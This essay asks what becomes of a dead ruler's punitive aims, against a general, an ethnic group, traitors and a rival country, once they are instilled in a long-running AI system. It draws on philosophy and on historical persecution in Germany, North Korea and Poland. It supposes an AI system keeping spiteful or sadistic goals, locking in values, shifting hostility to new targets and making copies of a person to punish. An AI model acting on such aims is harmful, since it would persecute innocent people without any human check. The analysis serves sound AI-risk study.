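# What Happens to a Dead Ruler's Punitive Aims When Their Targets No Longer Exist

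## What a punitive aim refers to and how its target can vanish

A punitive aim is a goal that someone should suffer, or stay downtrodden, because of what they did or what they are. Its target may be a rival, a people, a class of traitors or a neighbouring country. Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their punitive aims, and after a ruler's death the aims lasted only as long as the successors chose to pursue them. A powerful AI system that had taken on a ruler's aims might go on acting for centuries. By then the rival would be dead, and the people, the traitors and the neighbouring country might have changed beyond recognition or disappeared.

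No known study has directly tested what happens to a dead ruler's punitive aims when their targets no longer exist. The relevant work comes from the philosophy of language, the theory of punishment and AI research done for other purposes. We can use the philosophy to classify the aims a system might have, but not to determine which of them a real system would end up with.

There are some reasons to think the aims could last that long. Agents generally work to preserve their goals, because an agent whose goals change will stop pursuing the ones it has now. For this reason, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, expect an AI system's preferences to be "stickier" than other aspects of its behaviour. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could also hold an institution's values fixed for a very long time (value lock-in). These are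 arguments rather than findings, and Macé and colleagues say it is very unclear how design choices would shape the goals of a system whose training had gone wrong.

### A ruler with four enemies

Take an invented ruler who controls a powerful AI system and instils four aims in it:

- Punish General Osk, who once led a mutiny.
- Punish the Velli people and their descendants.
- Punish traitors to the state.
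- Keep the neighbouring country of Dray humiliated.

The aim against Osk depends on a name, the aim against the Velli on a lineage, the aim against traitors on a role, and the aim against Dray on a relation between two countries.

The system keeps running after the ruler dies. Two centuries later, Osk is long dead, the Velli have intermarried with everyone else, a new state governs the territory under a different constitution, and Dray has joined a federation. The ruler left no instructions for these changes.

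### This very one, or whoever fits

"Ralph believes that someone is a spy" can mean that Ralph thinks spies exist, or that he takes a particular person for a spy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* uses this example from W. V. Quine to introduce the contrast between attitudes about a particular thing (de re) and attitudes with a general content (de dicto). The same distinction applies to desires. In Quine's other example, a person who wants a sloop may have one particular boat in mind or may be happy with any sloop.

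The philosopher Keith Donnellan drew a similar distinction between two uses of descriptions. Someone who comes across Smith's body and exclaims that Smith's murderer is insane is using the description attributively, to talk about "whoever or whatever is the so-and-so" (quoted in deRosset's *Donnellan*, 2024). Someone who makes the same remark in court, watching the defendant babble, is using it referentially, to talk about that defendant. Feuerlein (2006) asks what happens if nobody murdered Smith. The first speaker has then called no one insane, while the second has still called the defendant insane, despite the false description.

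Suppose the ruler said "punish the traitors" with six disloyal ministers in mind. That aim targets those six, and would do so even if they were all innocent. If the ruler instead meant the words as a standing order, they cover anyone who commits treason, including people born long afterwards.

Names seem less likely than descriptions to shift to a new target. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) summarises Saul Kripke's account, on which an ordinary proper name refers to the same individual in every possible situation in which we use it to describe things. A later general therefore can't become Osk by behaving like Osk. But Kripke's account concerns names in human language. A machine may have learned "Osk" as a label for a bundle of traits, in which case the name would work more like a description.

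Here is how the four aims stand after two centuries on each reading.

| Aim | This very target | Whoever fits the description |
|---|---|---|
| Osk | None, since Osk is dead | None for "the general who led that mutiny"; possibly someone living for "a general who defies the government" |
| The Velli | None of the people alive in the ruler's day | Nearly everyone or nearly no one, depending on how much ancestry counts |
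| Traitors | None, since the traitors the ruler had in mind are dead | None if "the state" means the ruler's state; some if it means whichever state governs now |
| Dray | Dray itself, if membership in a federation leaves it a country | Whichever neighbour is now the rival, perhaps the whole federation |

For the Velli entry, suppose the Velli made up 1 per cent of the population, a generation takes 25 years, and people married without regard to ancestry. Two centuries is eight generations, so each person alive at the end has 2⁸ = 256 places for ancestors in the ruler's day. The chance that no Velli fills any of them is 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 8 per cent, so roughly 92 per cent of the population has a Velli ancestor. Yet the average person has only two or three Velli among 256 forebears, and practically no one is even a quarter Velli. The model is crude, because real family trees contain the same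 ancestor many times over and people tend to marry near home. Still, intermarriage can make "the descendants of the Velli" mean almost the whole country or almost nobody, depending on how much Velli ancestry is required, and the ruler never had to choose between these meanings.

In "traitor to the state", "the state" can be read in two ways. If it means the ruler's state, treason became impossible when that state fell. If it means whichever state holds power, treason is still possible, and the system would punish the ruler's remaining supporters, such as a loyalist plotting to restore the old regime.

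Dray is the only one of the four with a plausible target on the strict reading. But humiliation needs two parties, and the ruler wanted Dray humbled before a state that no longer exists, so it's hard to say what would count as success now.

### For its own sake, or as a means

It also matters why the ruler wanted the punishment. A ruler who wanted Osk punished only to deter further mutinies had an instrumental aim, and once mutiny is no longer possible, the punishment would no longer serve its purpose. A ruler who wanted Osk's suffering for its own sake had an intrinsic aim.

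The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) describes a thought experiment that separates an intrinsic desire for punishment from a desire for its useful effects. A judge must sentence a rapist who has since become too ill to commit another violent crime. The judge could secretly send the offender to a pleasant tropical island and release staged prison footage, so that the public would believe the punishment was real and potential criminals would still fear it. Many people feel this would be unjust even though it keeps the practical benefits of punishment, and the desire to punish that remains in such a case is intrinsic.

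Retributivism here means the view that the suffering of wrongdoers is good in itself. According to the entry, though, some retributivists think there is a duty to impose deserved punishment without thinking that the suffering has any value. The entry also reports Robert Nozick's view that revenge is personal and involves pleasure in another's suffering, while retribution need not be personal or involve that pleasure. If Osk's punishment was the ruler's revenge, it is unclear what remains of it when no avenger is left to enjoy it, whereas a retributive reason doesn't depend on there being an avenger.

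Retributive aims also have limits, because retributivists forbid punishing people who don't deserve it or punishing anyone more than their wrong deserves. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) adds that punishment must respond to an act or omission, so someone who oppresses people for their ethnicity and thinks of this as "punishment" is confused. Most of the aim against the Velli therefore doesn't qualify as punishment, although the ruler called it that. A system that had learned a real theory of just deserts would have no reason to punish a Velli child born two centuries later.

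Buhler (2025), in *Understanding Sadism*, defines sadism as a genuine preference for there to be more suffering, at least under some conditions. The definition doesn't require pleasure in the suffering, and it includes committed retributivists, who want wrongdoers to suffer because they think wrongdoers deserve it. That is too broad for this question, because hatred based on a belief that someone deserves to suffer might change when the belief changes. Sadism here means a preference for others' suffering for its own sake, independent of any belief that they deserve it.

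Macé and colleagues call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. Their examples are a general wish to frustrate others, vengefulness towards those who have done wrong, and hostility to a particular group. The aims against Osk and the traitors look like vengefulness, and the aim against the Velli looks like hostility to a group. Sadism differs from spite in that it concerns what people feel rather than what they want. The case of Dray fits spite better, since a country can lose the standing its people want for it without anyone in it being in pain. Spite and sadism often go together, because people usually suffer when someone thwarts them.

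### Punishing traitors if there are any, or having traitors to punish

The effect of a missing target also depends on whether the punitive aim is a conditional aim or an existence aim. A conditional aim is to punish a certain kind of wrongdoer if any exist, such as making anyone who betrays the state suffer for it. An existence aim is for there to be punished wrongdoers, such as traitors who suffer for their treason. Both aims lead to much the same conduct while traitors are plentiful. When none remain, a conditional aim leaves the system with nothing to do, but an existence aim still requires traitors to punish.

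The conditional aim "if there is a traitor, the traitor suffers" is equivalent to "there is no traitor who doesn't suffer", so a world without traitors satisfies it automatically. The forum essay *against conditional beneficence* makes this point about goals in general and compares them with promises. Breaking a promise is bad and keeping one is merely neutral, so nobody has a reason to make extra promises just to keep them. The comparison comes from Frick's *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'* (2014), which defends the view that our reasons to give people good lives are conditional on their existing.

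Suppose a world without traitors scores 0. Under the conditional aim, a traitor who receives full punishment adds 0 and one who escapes adds −1. Under the existence aim, the same traitors add +1 and 0. If the system catches and fully punishes nine traitors in ten, each new traitor adds −0.1 on average under the conditional aim and +0.9 under the existence aim. A system with the conditional aim therefore has a mild reason to prevent treason, while a system with the existence aim has a strong reason to cause it.

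A ruler could instil the wrong aim by accident. Rewarding the system during training for every traitor it punishes scores it by the existence rule, even if the ruler only wanted no traitor to escape punishment. The reward alone doesn't determine what goal the system ends up with, but training it this way is worrying.

Philosophers have found the same difficulty in retributivism itself. Campbell (2022), in *Axiological Retributivism and the Desert Neutrality Paradox*, imagines a machine that can make a perfect duplicate of Hitler, as evil as the original. If deserved suffering adds value to the world, then it seems better, other things being equal, to make the duplicate and punish it than not to. Campbell finds this absurd and "unpalatably sadistic". The natural repair is to say that deserved suffering is good only if the wrongdoer exists, and so gives no reason to create one.

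The repair runs into trouble when punishment comes in degrees. Campbell's argument carries over to two of the ruler's traitors, a minister and a spy:

1. In world A the minister suffers slightly less than deserved, and the spy never exists.
2. In world B the minister suffers exactly as deserved, and the spy suffers less than deserved.
3. In world C the minister suffers slightly less than deserved, and the spy suffers exactly as deserved.

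Suppose the spy's shortfall in B matters more than the minister's in C, so that C is better than B. B seems better than A, because the minister gets the right punishment in B and the spy's existence is supposed to be neutral. So C is better than A. But this contradicts the conditional view, which makes C and A equally good because C differs from A only in containing a spy who gets what spies deserve.

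Campbell suggests that it would be reasonable to give up the claim that deserved suffering is good. A fallback is to treat exact punishment as neutral and any shortfall or excess as bad. The spy's existence in B then counts against B, which removes the contradiction. For shortfalls, this is the conditional scoring rule given above. So a conditional aim can be coherent, in its simplest form as an aim against wrongdoers going unpunished. This doesn't show whether training would produce that form.

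### What could happen to the aims

Three outcomes are possible. An aim may lapse, directing no action because nothing in the world fits its target. The aim against Osk would lapse if the system took the name strictly and treated the aim as conditional. An aim may instead be redirected to the old target's successors or to others who resemble it, as when the system turns from Dray to the federation. Or it may widen into a goal of harming people in general. Harming 92 per cent of a population for having a Velli ancestor would not be widening, since the system would still spare the other 8 per cent.

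Which outcome to expect turns on four questions, and the answers need not be the same for all four aims.

If the ruler hated the Velli for a massacre they never committed, correcting that belief might remove the aim of punishing them, particularly in a system built to follow the ruler's extrapolated volition, meaning what the ruler would have wanted after learning more and thinking longer. The hatred would remain if it had never depended on the massacre.

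A goal may contain terms, such as "the state" or "the Velli", for things that are no longer in a system's picture of the world. The system then has to match those terms to something new or leave them referring to nothing. The table above shows how much depends on the match.

When a ruler trains a system to punish one particular general, the system may instead learn from the examples to punish anyone who fits a description, or it may learn a broader readiness to hurt people.

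The system might interpret the ruler's words itself, or it might defer to officials, a court, or a replica of the ruler, which is a digital imitation that people consult to learn what the ruler would have said.

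## The view that the aims lapse

The most hopeful answer is that a ruler's punitive aims disappear along with their targets. One main argument for this is that an aim against Osk has nothing left to act on once Osk is gone. The other is that much of a ruler's cruelty may serve only to keep the ruler in power, which a dead ruler no longer needs.

### Aims with nothing to refer to

Suppose the system carries out the ruler's wishes and adds nothing of its own. Its task is complete once Osk has served the full sentence, and the order is void if Osk dies unpunished. Punishing somebody else wouldn't carry out the order, just as taking a stranger to lunch wouldn't keep a promise to take a friend who has since died.

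*Desires with Presuppositions* (2008), a blog post, explains a theory of desire by the philosophers Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley that fits this case. On their account, a desire has both an object and a condition under which it applies. A child's desire for Santa to have a nice Christmas isn't frustrated, because there is no Santa. Someone who wants ice cream later, if they still feel like it, loses nothing when the craving passes. McDaniel and Bradley call such desires cancelled and compare them to conditional bets, which nobody wins or loses if the condition fails. They also draw on P. F. Strawson's remark about the statement that the king of France is wise. Since France has no king, the question of whether the statement is true doesn't arise. Likewise, if the ruler wanted Osk to suffer on the condition that Osk was alive, Osk's death cancels the desire.

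It isn't obvious that the ruler's desire had this condition, and *Desires with Presuppositions* warns against finding hidden conditions everywhere. Someone who wants tea only if there is sugar probably just wants tea with sugar, and running out of sugar thwarts that desire. The paper suggests asking whether missing out is bad from the point of view of the person with the desire. The ruler might well have been furious to hear that Osk had died peacefully in bed, in which case the death thwarted the aim rather than cancelling it.

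Whether the aim is thwarted or cancelled, the system has nothing to do as long as Osk is out of reach. But unlike a cancelled aim, a thwarted aim gives the system a reason to look for a remedy, such as disgracing Osk's memory or rebuilding Osk from records, because the system still counts Osk's escape as a loss.

Cancellation may not be enough for the argument from reference. A commenter on the post suggests that people with a conditional desire would rather see it satisfied than cancelled. If the ruler's desire to punish traitors worked like that, it would actually be an existence aim, so the argument works only if the aim is strictly conditional.

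### Cruelty as a way of staying in power

The argument about rulers comes from Habryka's LessWrong essay *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026), where CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition. Habryka imagines Putin with everything he wants, no need to hold on to Russia, and the ability to make himself smarter and wiser. Habryka thinks the result would probably be good, and far better than an empty universe or one shaped by inhuman values. This claim is weaker than the view that punitive aims lapse, since Habryka allows that such a ruler might torture some enemies forever. Still, several steps of the argument bear on how long the aims would last and how far they would reach.

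The first step draws on *The Dictator's Handbook*, a popular political science book. A ruler who depends on a small group of supporters has to buy off cronies, crush rivals and suppress everyone else to stay in power, whatever the ruler would personally like. Habryka guesses that Putin doesn't enjoy faking elections or disposing of generals who try to overthrow him. If the invented ruler was like this, the aims against Osk and the traitors were instrumental to staying in power, and they lost their purpose when the ruler died, even if Osk and the traitors were still alive.

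But the aims can lapse on these grounds only if the system has learned what the punishment was for. A system that learned to punish traitors without learning why could not detect that the reason no longer applied.

Some people also seem to value domination for itself. Thane Ruthenis, replying to the essay, argues that plenty of people enjoy terrorising others, as distinct from being admired, and that many like having an outgroup they are allowed to treat cruelly. Another commenter suspects that ruthlessness adopted as a means often becomes something people value and defend. A third points out that Stalin and the Kim dynasty became more brutal once the checks on their power disappeared, the opposite of what we'd expect if insecurity were the cause. These examples aren't conclusive, because an absolute ruler can still feel insecure, but Habryka's account of what rulers privately want is also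 guesswork.

One commenter on the essay sorts preferences by whether people would keep them if acting on them stopped feeling good. People stop watching films they don't enjoy, but parents keep looking after their children through miserable stretches. The commenter thinks dominating others is more like watching films. If so, domination has no purpose once the ruler is no longer there to enjoy it, and a system that had learned this would stop. But the commenter wouldn't bet the fate of the world on it, and a system trained on the ruler's orders might learn to dominate people without learning that the ruler's enjoyment was the purpose.

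### How far hatred of particular people can go

Some rulers hate their enemies intrinsically, but Habryka argues that this hatred has a limited scale. A ruler who hated someone called Bob could torture him on Earth forever, and do the same to thousands of others, while a vast civilisation flourished elsewhere. A thousand victims among a trillion people would be one in a billion.

To outweigh the good in such a future, the ruler would have to create new people to torture, such as trillions of copies of Bob. Habryka thinks this would take an unusual bet on decision theory and an "oddly enlightened perspective on other people's values". The phrase is obscure, but Habryka seems to mean that someone who hates Bob ordinarily wants Bob himself to suffer. Making copies would seem pointless without some theory on which hurting them also hurts Bob.

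A commenter in the essay's thread calls this picture of hatred "way too cognitive", arguing that an obsessive hater doesn't consider theories of personal identity. The hater is infuriated by anything to do with Bob, and no amount of pain is enough. Once Bob is suffering as much as possible, making more Bobs is the only thing that still feels like hurting him more. Habryka responds that this sounds like a dysfunctional loop that few people would endorse on reflection, which raises the separate question of whether reflection removes hatred.

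A machine could end up making copies of Osk without either the fury or the theory. That depends on whether its aim has an upper limit. A machine that aims to make Osk suffer in proportion to the mutiny can finish, but one that aims to make Osk suffer as much as possible never can. If the second machine also counts copies as Osk, it has a reason to make as many as it can.

Other commenters question whether cruelty would stay small. One sees no reason why a considered taste for torture should grow less with resources than other human tastes. Another objects that Habryka gives no good reason for expecting a ruler to fill the universe with happy people but not with victims. Habryka concedes that a ruler who actively wanted torture, rather than hating particular people, would be a harder case, but puts the chance that Putin is like this at about 3 per cent.

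Habryka also argues that beings made for a purpose probably wouldn't suffer. The ideal cow for meat production is a mass of growing muscle and fat with no mind, and an ideal admirer or battlefield opponent might also lack whatever makes suffering possible. That may be right about admirers, but the argument applies much less well to punitive aims, because the ruler wanted traitors to suffer.

### Whether such rulers are rare

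The essay's remaining defence is that people broken enough to fill the universe with victims rarely hold power. Habryka thinks doing this would take a fanatical devotion incompatible with running a state, because rulers face constant competition and need largely intact minds to survive it. The commenter who described obsessive hatred agrees that this may be true while someone is gaining power, but says the incentive to stay sane disappears once the ruler feels secure.

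One commenter on a later forum post, *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026), guesses that about 1 per cent of people have more sadism than empathy when they are under no pressure. The commenter puts the risk that an all-powerful ruler would be such a person at about 10 per cent, because people who lack empathy seek out power and often get it. Another commenter objects that the pursuit of power may reward hurting people as a means without favouring those who enjoy it, just as baseball players have to run to get on base but those who love running have no advantage. The second commenter accepts, though, that sadists may be overrepresented among the powerful because they look for positions where they can be cruel. All of this is guesswork, but even a 10 per cent chance would be alarming if one ruler's wishes were going to shape the whole future.

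Habryka also assumes that the ruler would create something good to weigh against the harm. A commenter doubts this, arguing that a selfish dictator might leave most of the available resources untouched to prolong their own life, and keep only a small group of people living and dying at their whim. The terror would then be about as extensive as the flourishing. Habryka replies that most people want children and want their children to have children, and that these descendants would eventually fill the cosmos.

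The case of a selfish ruler gets worse when the ruler dies, because wishes for comfort, admiration and a long life end with the ruler, but a standing order to punish traitors may not. If the system had no broader instructions, punishment could be the only one of the ruler's aims it still carried out.

The argument is about a ruler who reflects with help from an AI system on the ruler's side. One commenter thinks Putin probably wouldn't reflect on anything crucial even if he had such a system, and Habryka agrees that most worlds in which Putin gained this power would go worse than the one in the essay. The essay therefore gives some reason to expect the aims to lapse in a system that follows the ruler's extrapolated volition, but much less reason to expect this in a system that holds the four aims exactly as the ruler stated them.

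### Punishing the dead

For a system that takes its orders literally, the main argument that the aims lapse is that the orders no longer refer to anyone. This assumes that Osk cannot be punished after death, but people have sometimes acted as though the dead could be punished.

In January 897, about nine months after Pope Formosus died, Pope Stephen VI put his corpse on trial. A deacon answered for the dead man, whose body sat propped on a throne. The court, now known as the Cadaver Synod, convicted Formosus of perjury and other offences and declared his papacy void. Stephen's men cut three fingers from the corpse's right hand and later threw the body into the Tiber. Two synods in 898 confirmed that the verdict was void and banned future trials of corpses, but Pope Sergius III, who took office in 904, annulled Formosus's ordinations again.

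Oliver Cromwell had been dead for two years when the English House of Commons ordered his punishment in December 1660, after the restoration of the monarchy he had helped to overthrow. The Commons resolved to dig up Cromwell, Henry Ireton, John Bradshaw and Thomas Pride, "whether buried in Westminster Abbey, or elsewhere", drag them to the gallows at Tyburn, hang them in their coffins and bury them underneath. Four days later it accepted an addition from the Lords asking the Dean of Westminster to have the abbey's officers help.

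Both punishments had political uses. The verdict against Formosus invalidated his official acts, and hanging Cromwell's corpse advertised the restored monarchy's victory. They are therefore weak evidence that anyone wanted to make the dead suffer as an end in itself. But they show that a named person can remain a target after death, and a system that learned about punishment from human history could draw on these precedents.

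Heathwood (2025), in *Posthumous Harm*, has the impression that most people deny that events after your death can harm you. But Melissaris, in *Posthumous 'Punishment'*, describes a widely shared intuition that the dead should still be blamed and that the state should respond to their crimes. In a recent British case, the "trial of the facts" concerning Lord Janner, a hearing on whether he had done what prosecutors alleged, did not go ahead after he died. Melissaris thinks the rule of law can justify the decision not to hold it, but wants institutions to change so that the state can respond after an alleged wrongdoer's death.

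Fazeli (2026), in *The Boundaries of Blameworthiness*, goes further and argues that wrongdoers can both deserve and receive harm after they die. On this account, a "Human Subject" survives the body as the bearer of a person's interests, projects and reputation, and is harmed when these are damaged. The Cadaver Synod would therefore have punished Formosus. An objection that goes back to Epicurus is that nothing of us remains to be harmed. Fazeli replies that some things outlast their source, as the smell of coffee lingers after the cup is empty. But the smell isn't the coffee, so the analogy doesn't show that the person survives. Fazeli also denies that surviving interests are themselves the victims, because only people can deserve harm. Yet it's hard to see why a collection of interests and a biography should count as a person when the interests alone don't.

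Under Fazeli's theory, Osk could still be a target, but the aim could also end, because the dead become less blameworthy as they receive the harm they deserve. In one of Fazeli's examples, a grandfather dies after buying expensive plants with money he owed. His grandchild sells the plants against his wishes to give him what he deserves, and afterwards he deserves less harm. By the same reasoning, a system could disgrace Osk's memory for a time, and the aim would then be complete.

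Whether the aim lapses depends largely on what the punishment was supposed to achieve. Jefferson, in *Blaming the dead*, points out that blaming the dead is impossible if blame by definition aims to communicate with wrongdoers or improve them, though Jefferson thinks it can make sense on other accounts. Similarly, if the ruler wanted Osk to feel pain or remorse, the aim lapses when Osk dies, but if the ruler wanted Osk's name to be a disgrace, the system could go on pulling down statues and rewriting textbooks for as long as anyone remembered the mutiny.

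### Whether a copy of Osk would be Osk

A powerful system might also try to bring Osk back. Chalmers (2014), in *Uploading*, regards making a digital version of a person from old brain scans as closely akin to ordinary uploading, differing mainly in the delay. If uploading preserves a person, a scan of Osk's brain might be enough to restore Osk centuries later. An imitation based on Osk's letters and speeches would have a much weaker claim to be Osk.

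John Locke held that people are accountable only for what they remember doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* quotes his question about punishing someone for acts they can't remember: "what difference is there between that punishment, and being created miserable?" A copy of Osk with no memory of the mutiny would be a creature made to suffer, but one that remembered it would seem to pass Locke's test, as would a thousand such copies.

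However, a thousand copies can't all be the same person as Osk. In *Does Division Multiply Desert?* (2014), Pummer considers the principle that you can deserve punishment for an act only if you are the same person who did it, and applies it to someone who divides into two people, Lefty and Righty. The original person can't be both, because Lefty and Righty would then be the same person as each other, yet tickling Lefty doesn't make Righty laugh. So under a system that required strict identity, at most one copy could count as Osk, and making trillions of them would be pointless. That supports Habryka's view that creating copies to torture takes unusual beliefs.

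But desert can multiply if the copies inherit it without being strictly identical to Osk. Suppose the mutiny deserves ten years in prison.

1. The system makes one copy, which deserves the ten years.
2. It makes another copy in the next room. The newcomer's existence shouldn't change what the original copy deserves, which is still ten years.
3. The newcomer has the same history and the same claim to be Osk, so it deserves ten years too.
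4. The copies now deserve twenty years between them for a single mutiny.

Pummer finds this conflict in the popular belief that wrongdoers ought to be punished even if they have repented and the punishment would benefit no one. We must either give up that belief or accept that dividing a person can multiply the punishment deserved. The second option has a potentially serious problem when people fuse. Other philosophers disagree with parts of this account. *There's No Need to Rethink Desert* defends the popular belief against Pummer. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* (2020) argues that theories of identity that rule out splitting are deeply problematic, especially for criminal punishment. For instance, if duplication ended a person's identity, a murderer could escape justice by being copied.

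A retributive system that accepted the multiplication would treat a trillion copies of Osk as deserving a trillion sentences, without hating Osk. A conditional aim would give it no reason to make the copies, but the aim would apply again if a historian reconstructed Osk to study the mutiny. An aim that has lapsed for lack of a target remains in the system and can resume when something new counts as the target.

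### How the four aims fare

The case for lapse is strongest for Osk. The aim gives the system nothing to do if the ruler wanted a living Osk to suffer, the system interprets the name strictly, and nobody makes a copy that the system accepts as Osk. An explicit rule that death ends punishment, like the 898 ban on trying corpses, would remove much of the remaining doubt.

The aim against traitors lapses if its purpose was to keep the ruler in power, or if "the state" meant the ruler's own state. Otherwise it continues as long as people commit treason.

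Dray can outlive everyone who was alive in the ruler's day, so the aim of keeping it below the ruler's state doesn't lapse when those people die. But once that state is gone, asking whether Dray ranks below it is like asking whether the king of France is wise, because both questions are about something that doesn't exist. The aim would lapse in a system that had learned to keep Dray below the ruler's state, but not in one that had learned only to keep Dray weak.

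The view is weakest for the Velli. The ruler included their descendants, so every birth can supply a new target. If the ruler hated the Velli for who they were, that reason for harming them remains even when the ruler no longer needs to hold power. After two centuries of intermarriage, nearly the whole population may count as Velli, so the hatred is not limited in scale as it would be with a few thousand named enemies. Even if the Velli disappeared, the aim might not lapse. A commenter on Habryka's essay observes that someone who hates a group may want a world without it, or may want the group to exist and be in pain.

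## The view that the aims pass to new targets

On the view that the aims pass to new targets, hostility shifts to somebody else when the old enemy is gone. The system might punish Osk's great-grandchildren, a popular young general who resembles Osk, or whoever is now making trouble for the government.

### Descent, resemblance and role

Hostility can pass to a new target in three ways: by descent, to the enemy's children; by resemblance, to people who look or act like the enemy; or by role, to whoever now opposes the order that the enemy opposed. In the case of role, a clerk could replace a mutinous general as the target even if the two have nothing else in common.

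Taking one of these routes is sometimes consistent with what the ruler wanted. The aim against the Velli already covers their descendants, but a system that punished Osk's great-grandchild would have changed the aim against Osk.

A test based on descent needs a rule for the children of mixed marriages. If one Velli ancestor is enough, about 92 per cent of the population counts as Velli after two centuries, on the assumptions used earlier. If Velli status passes only from father to child, the Velli stay at roughly 1 per cent however much they intermarry, because every child has exactly one father. The aim has targets under either rule, but the second produces a small permanent caste.

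Whether a new target resembles the old one depends on which traits are compared. A ruler who feared Osk's popularity with the troops would see Osk in another popular general, while a machine might have picked up on Osk's accent or home province. Experiments on language models are needed to show how far they carry a habit from one setting into another.

### Why opponents never run out

Families die out, and eventually there may be nobody who looks or acts much like Osk. A role is less likely to go unfilled, because new people can always take it on. Every government has somebody who objects to it. If the system jails all the current opponents, others will replace them, some because of the jailings.

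A system that judges loyalty by comparison will always have new targets. If it treats the least loyal 1 per cent of citizens as traitors, that share will count as traitors every year, even if the whole country has become more loyal than the ruler ever hoped.

The system would also find new targets by mistake. In a country of 10 million people, all of them loyal, a test for treason that correctly clears 99 per cent of loyal people would still wrongly label 100,000 people traitors. A system that kept track of how rare real traitors had become would discount these results, but one that acted on the test alone would go on punishing people indefinitely.

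This can happen even with a conditional aim, because the system only has to keep believing that there are traitors, not want them to exist.

### Six centuries of hostility in German towns

The best quantitative evidence that hostility can outlive its original targets comes from Germany. When the Black Death arrived in 1348, many Christians accused Jews of poisoning the wells, and over the next two years many towns murdered their Jewish residents. *Persecution Perpetuated* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012) tests whether those towns were more hostile to Jews nearly 600 years later. Of the 325 towns it identifies with Jewish residents in both periods and clear records of what happened during the plague, 235 had a pogrom at that time.

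| Later hostility | Towns with a plague pogrom | Towns without one |
|---|---|---|
| Physical attacks on Jews in the 1920s | 8.2% of towns | 1.1% of towns |
| Nazi vote in May 1928 | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| Synagogue damaged or destroyed in 1938 | 93.8% of towns | 79.1% of towns |
| Deportations per 100 Jews living there in 1933 | 35.6 | 24.2 |

Voigtländer and Voth chose the 1928 election because the Nazi Party was still campaigning openly on anti-Semitism. The party later courted middle-class and protest voters, and by 1933 the link between medieval pogroms and the Nazi vote had vanished.

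Voigtländer and Voth also compared each town with its two nearest neighbours that had the opposite history, typically about 20 miles away, to check whether lasting differences such as wealth or location explained the result. The gap in attacks during the 1920s was still about 8 percentage points. Wertheim and Königheim, for example, are 6.4 miles apart. Wertheim, which had a plague pogrom, gave the Nazis 8.1 per cent of its vote in 1928, while Königheim, which had none, gave them 1.6 per cent.

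The figure for attacks in the 1920s is less reliable than it looks, because the sample has only 20 attacks and just one was in a town without a medieval pogrom. A second attack in such a town would have halved the ratio. The other measures also show the link, so it probably isn't due to chance, but it is weak. Of the 232 towns with a medieval pogrom and records for the 1920s, 213 had no attack in that decade, and a town's medieval history, size and religious make-up together account for only about 5 per cent of the variation in attacks.

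Jewish communities had largely disappeared from Germany by 1550 and didn't return in larger numbers until the seventeenth century, so in many towns the Jews of the 1920s can't have descended from the people the town had attacked. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that parents passed their hostility on to their children, helped by passion plays and by church carvings that mocked Jews. The Bavarian town of Deggendorf celebrated its pogrom of 1337 every year until 1968. Voigtländer and Voth also cite England, where hostility persisted between 1290 and 1656 with almost no Jews in the country. Their account of how the hostility was passed on is plausible, but the town data don't measure it directly.

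The accusation against Jews changed over time. In 1349 people accused them of poisoning wells, and after 1918 people blamed them for Germany's defeat in the war. If the ruler's subjects hated the Velli in the same way, disproving the old massacre story might achieve little, because somebody would invent a new accusation.

Voigtländer and Voth acknowledge that they can't distinguish anti-Semitism from a hatred of minorities in general, since Jews were Germany's largest minority in both periods. If the hatred was specific to Jews, the towns kept one target for six centuries, but if it was general, they kept a readiness to turn on whichever minority was present, which is much closer to redirection.

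### How a role became a bloodline in North Korea

In the late 1950s Kim Il-sung's government began sorting North Koreans by political reliability. *Marked for Life* (Collins, 2012) describes the resulting system, songbun, as having 51 categories in three broad classes. Kim announced in 1958 that 25 per cent of the population belonged to the core class, 55 per cent to the wavering class and 20 per cent to the hostile class. The hostile class included people who had opposed Kim's rise or collaborated with Japan or South Korea, along with landowners and religious leaders who had done well under Japanese rule. Human Rights Watch's *North Korea's Caste System* (2016) reports that over several decades the government put about 3.2 million people in the hostile class and moved many of them to poor, isolated areas.

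Most of these people were targeted for a role they had played, but their children partly inherit their songbun. Land reform abolished landlords in 1946, and nobody in North Korea can be one today. Their descendants still belong to the hostile class, which Liberty in North Korea, a charity that helps refugees, puts at 27 per cent of the population. That figure and Kim's may come from different kinds of count, so we can't conclude from them that the class has grown, but there is no sign in them that it shrank as the landlords died.

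Songbun is probably the closest human parallel to the invented ruler's system. After Kim Il-sung died in 1994, his classification continued to operate through written categories and personal files. By 2019 officials could look up the files in a digital system named "Faithful Servant 2.0", according to *Shades of Parallel Oppression*.

The parallel is imperfect because Kim's family still rules. Collins argues that the classes help the family keep political control, so Kim's son and grandson had their own reasons to preserve them. A system that had outlived its ruler's dynasty would have no such reason unless it had adopted the aim as its own.

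Even in North Korea, where the government holds relatives of accused people in political prison camps through "guilt by association", punishment by descent has softened a little. OHCHR's *Situation of human rights in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2025), a United Nations report that draws on interviews with 314 victims and witnesses, describes accounts that the practice has become less rigorous in recent years and that camps have released some children and grandchildren of the accused.

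### Poland's campaign against "Zionists"

In communist Poland the target changed in the opposite direction, from a people to a role. More than 3 million Jews had lived in the country before the Second World War, and about 90 per cent of them died in the Holocaust, according to the history website Not Even Past. By 1967 only 25,000 to 30,000 remained in a population of 32 million. The government still ran a nationwide campaign against them in 1968.

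*Anti-Zionism as a Multipurpose Policy Instrument* (Stola 2006) traces how Poland's anti-Zionist campaign of 1967–68 started. After Israel defeated the Soviet Union's Arab allies in the Six Day War of June 1967, the Polish security service reported that Polish Jews were celebrating. Władysław Gomułka, the party leader, warned in a speech that Poland didn't want a "fifth column". In March 1968 students protested against the censorship of a play. Within three days a newspaper blamed "Zionists" for the unrest, and party officials were soon organising thousands of rallies. A purge spread from ministers down to schoolteachers and factory foremen. About 13,000 people, roughly half of the country's Jews, applied to emigrate to Israel between 1968 and 1970.

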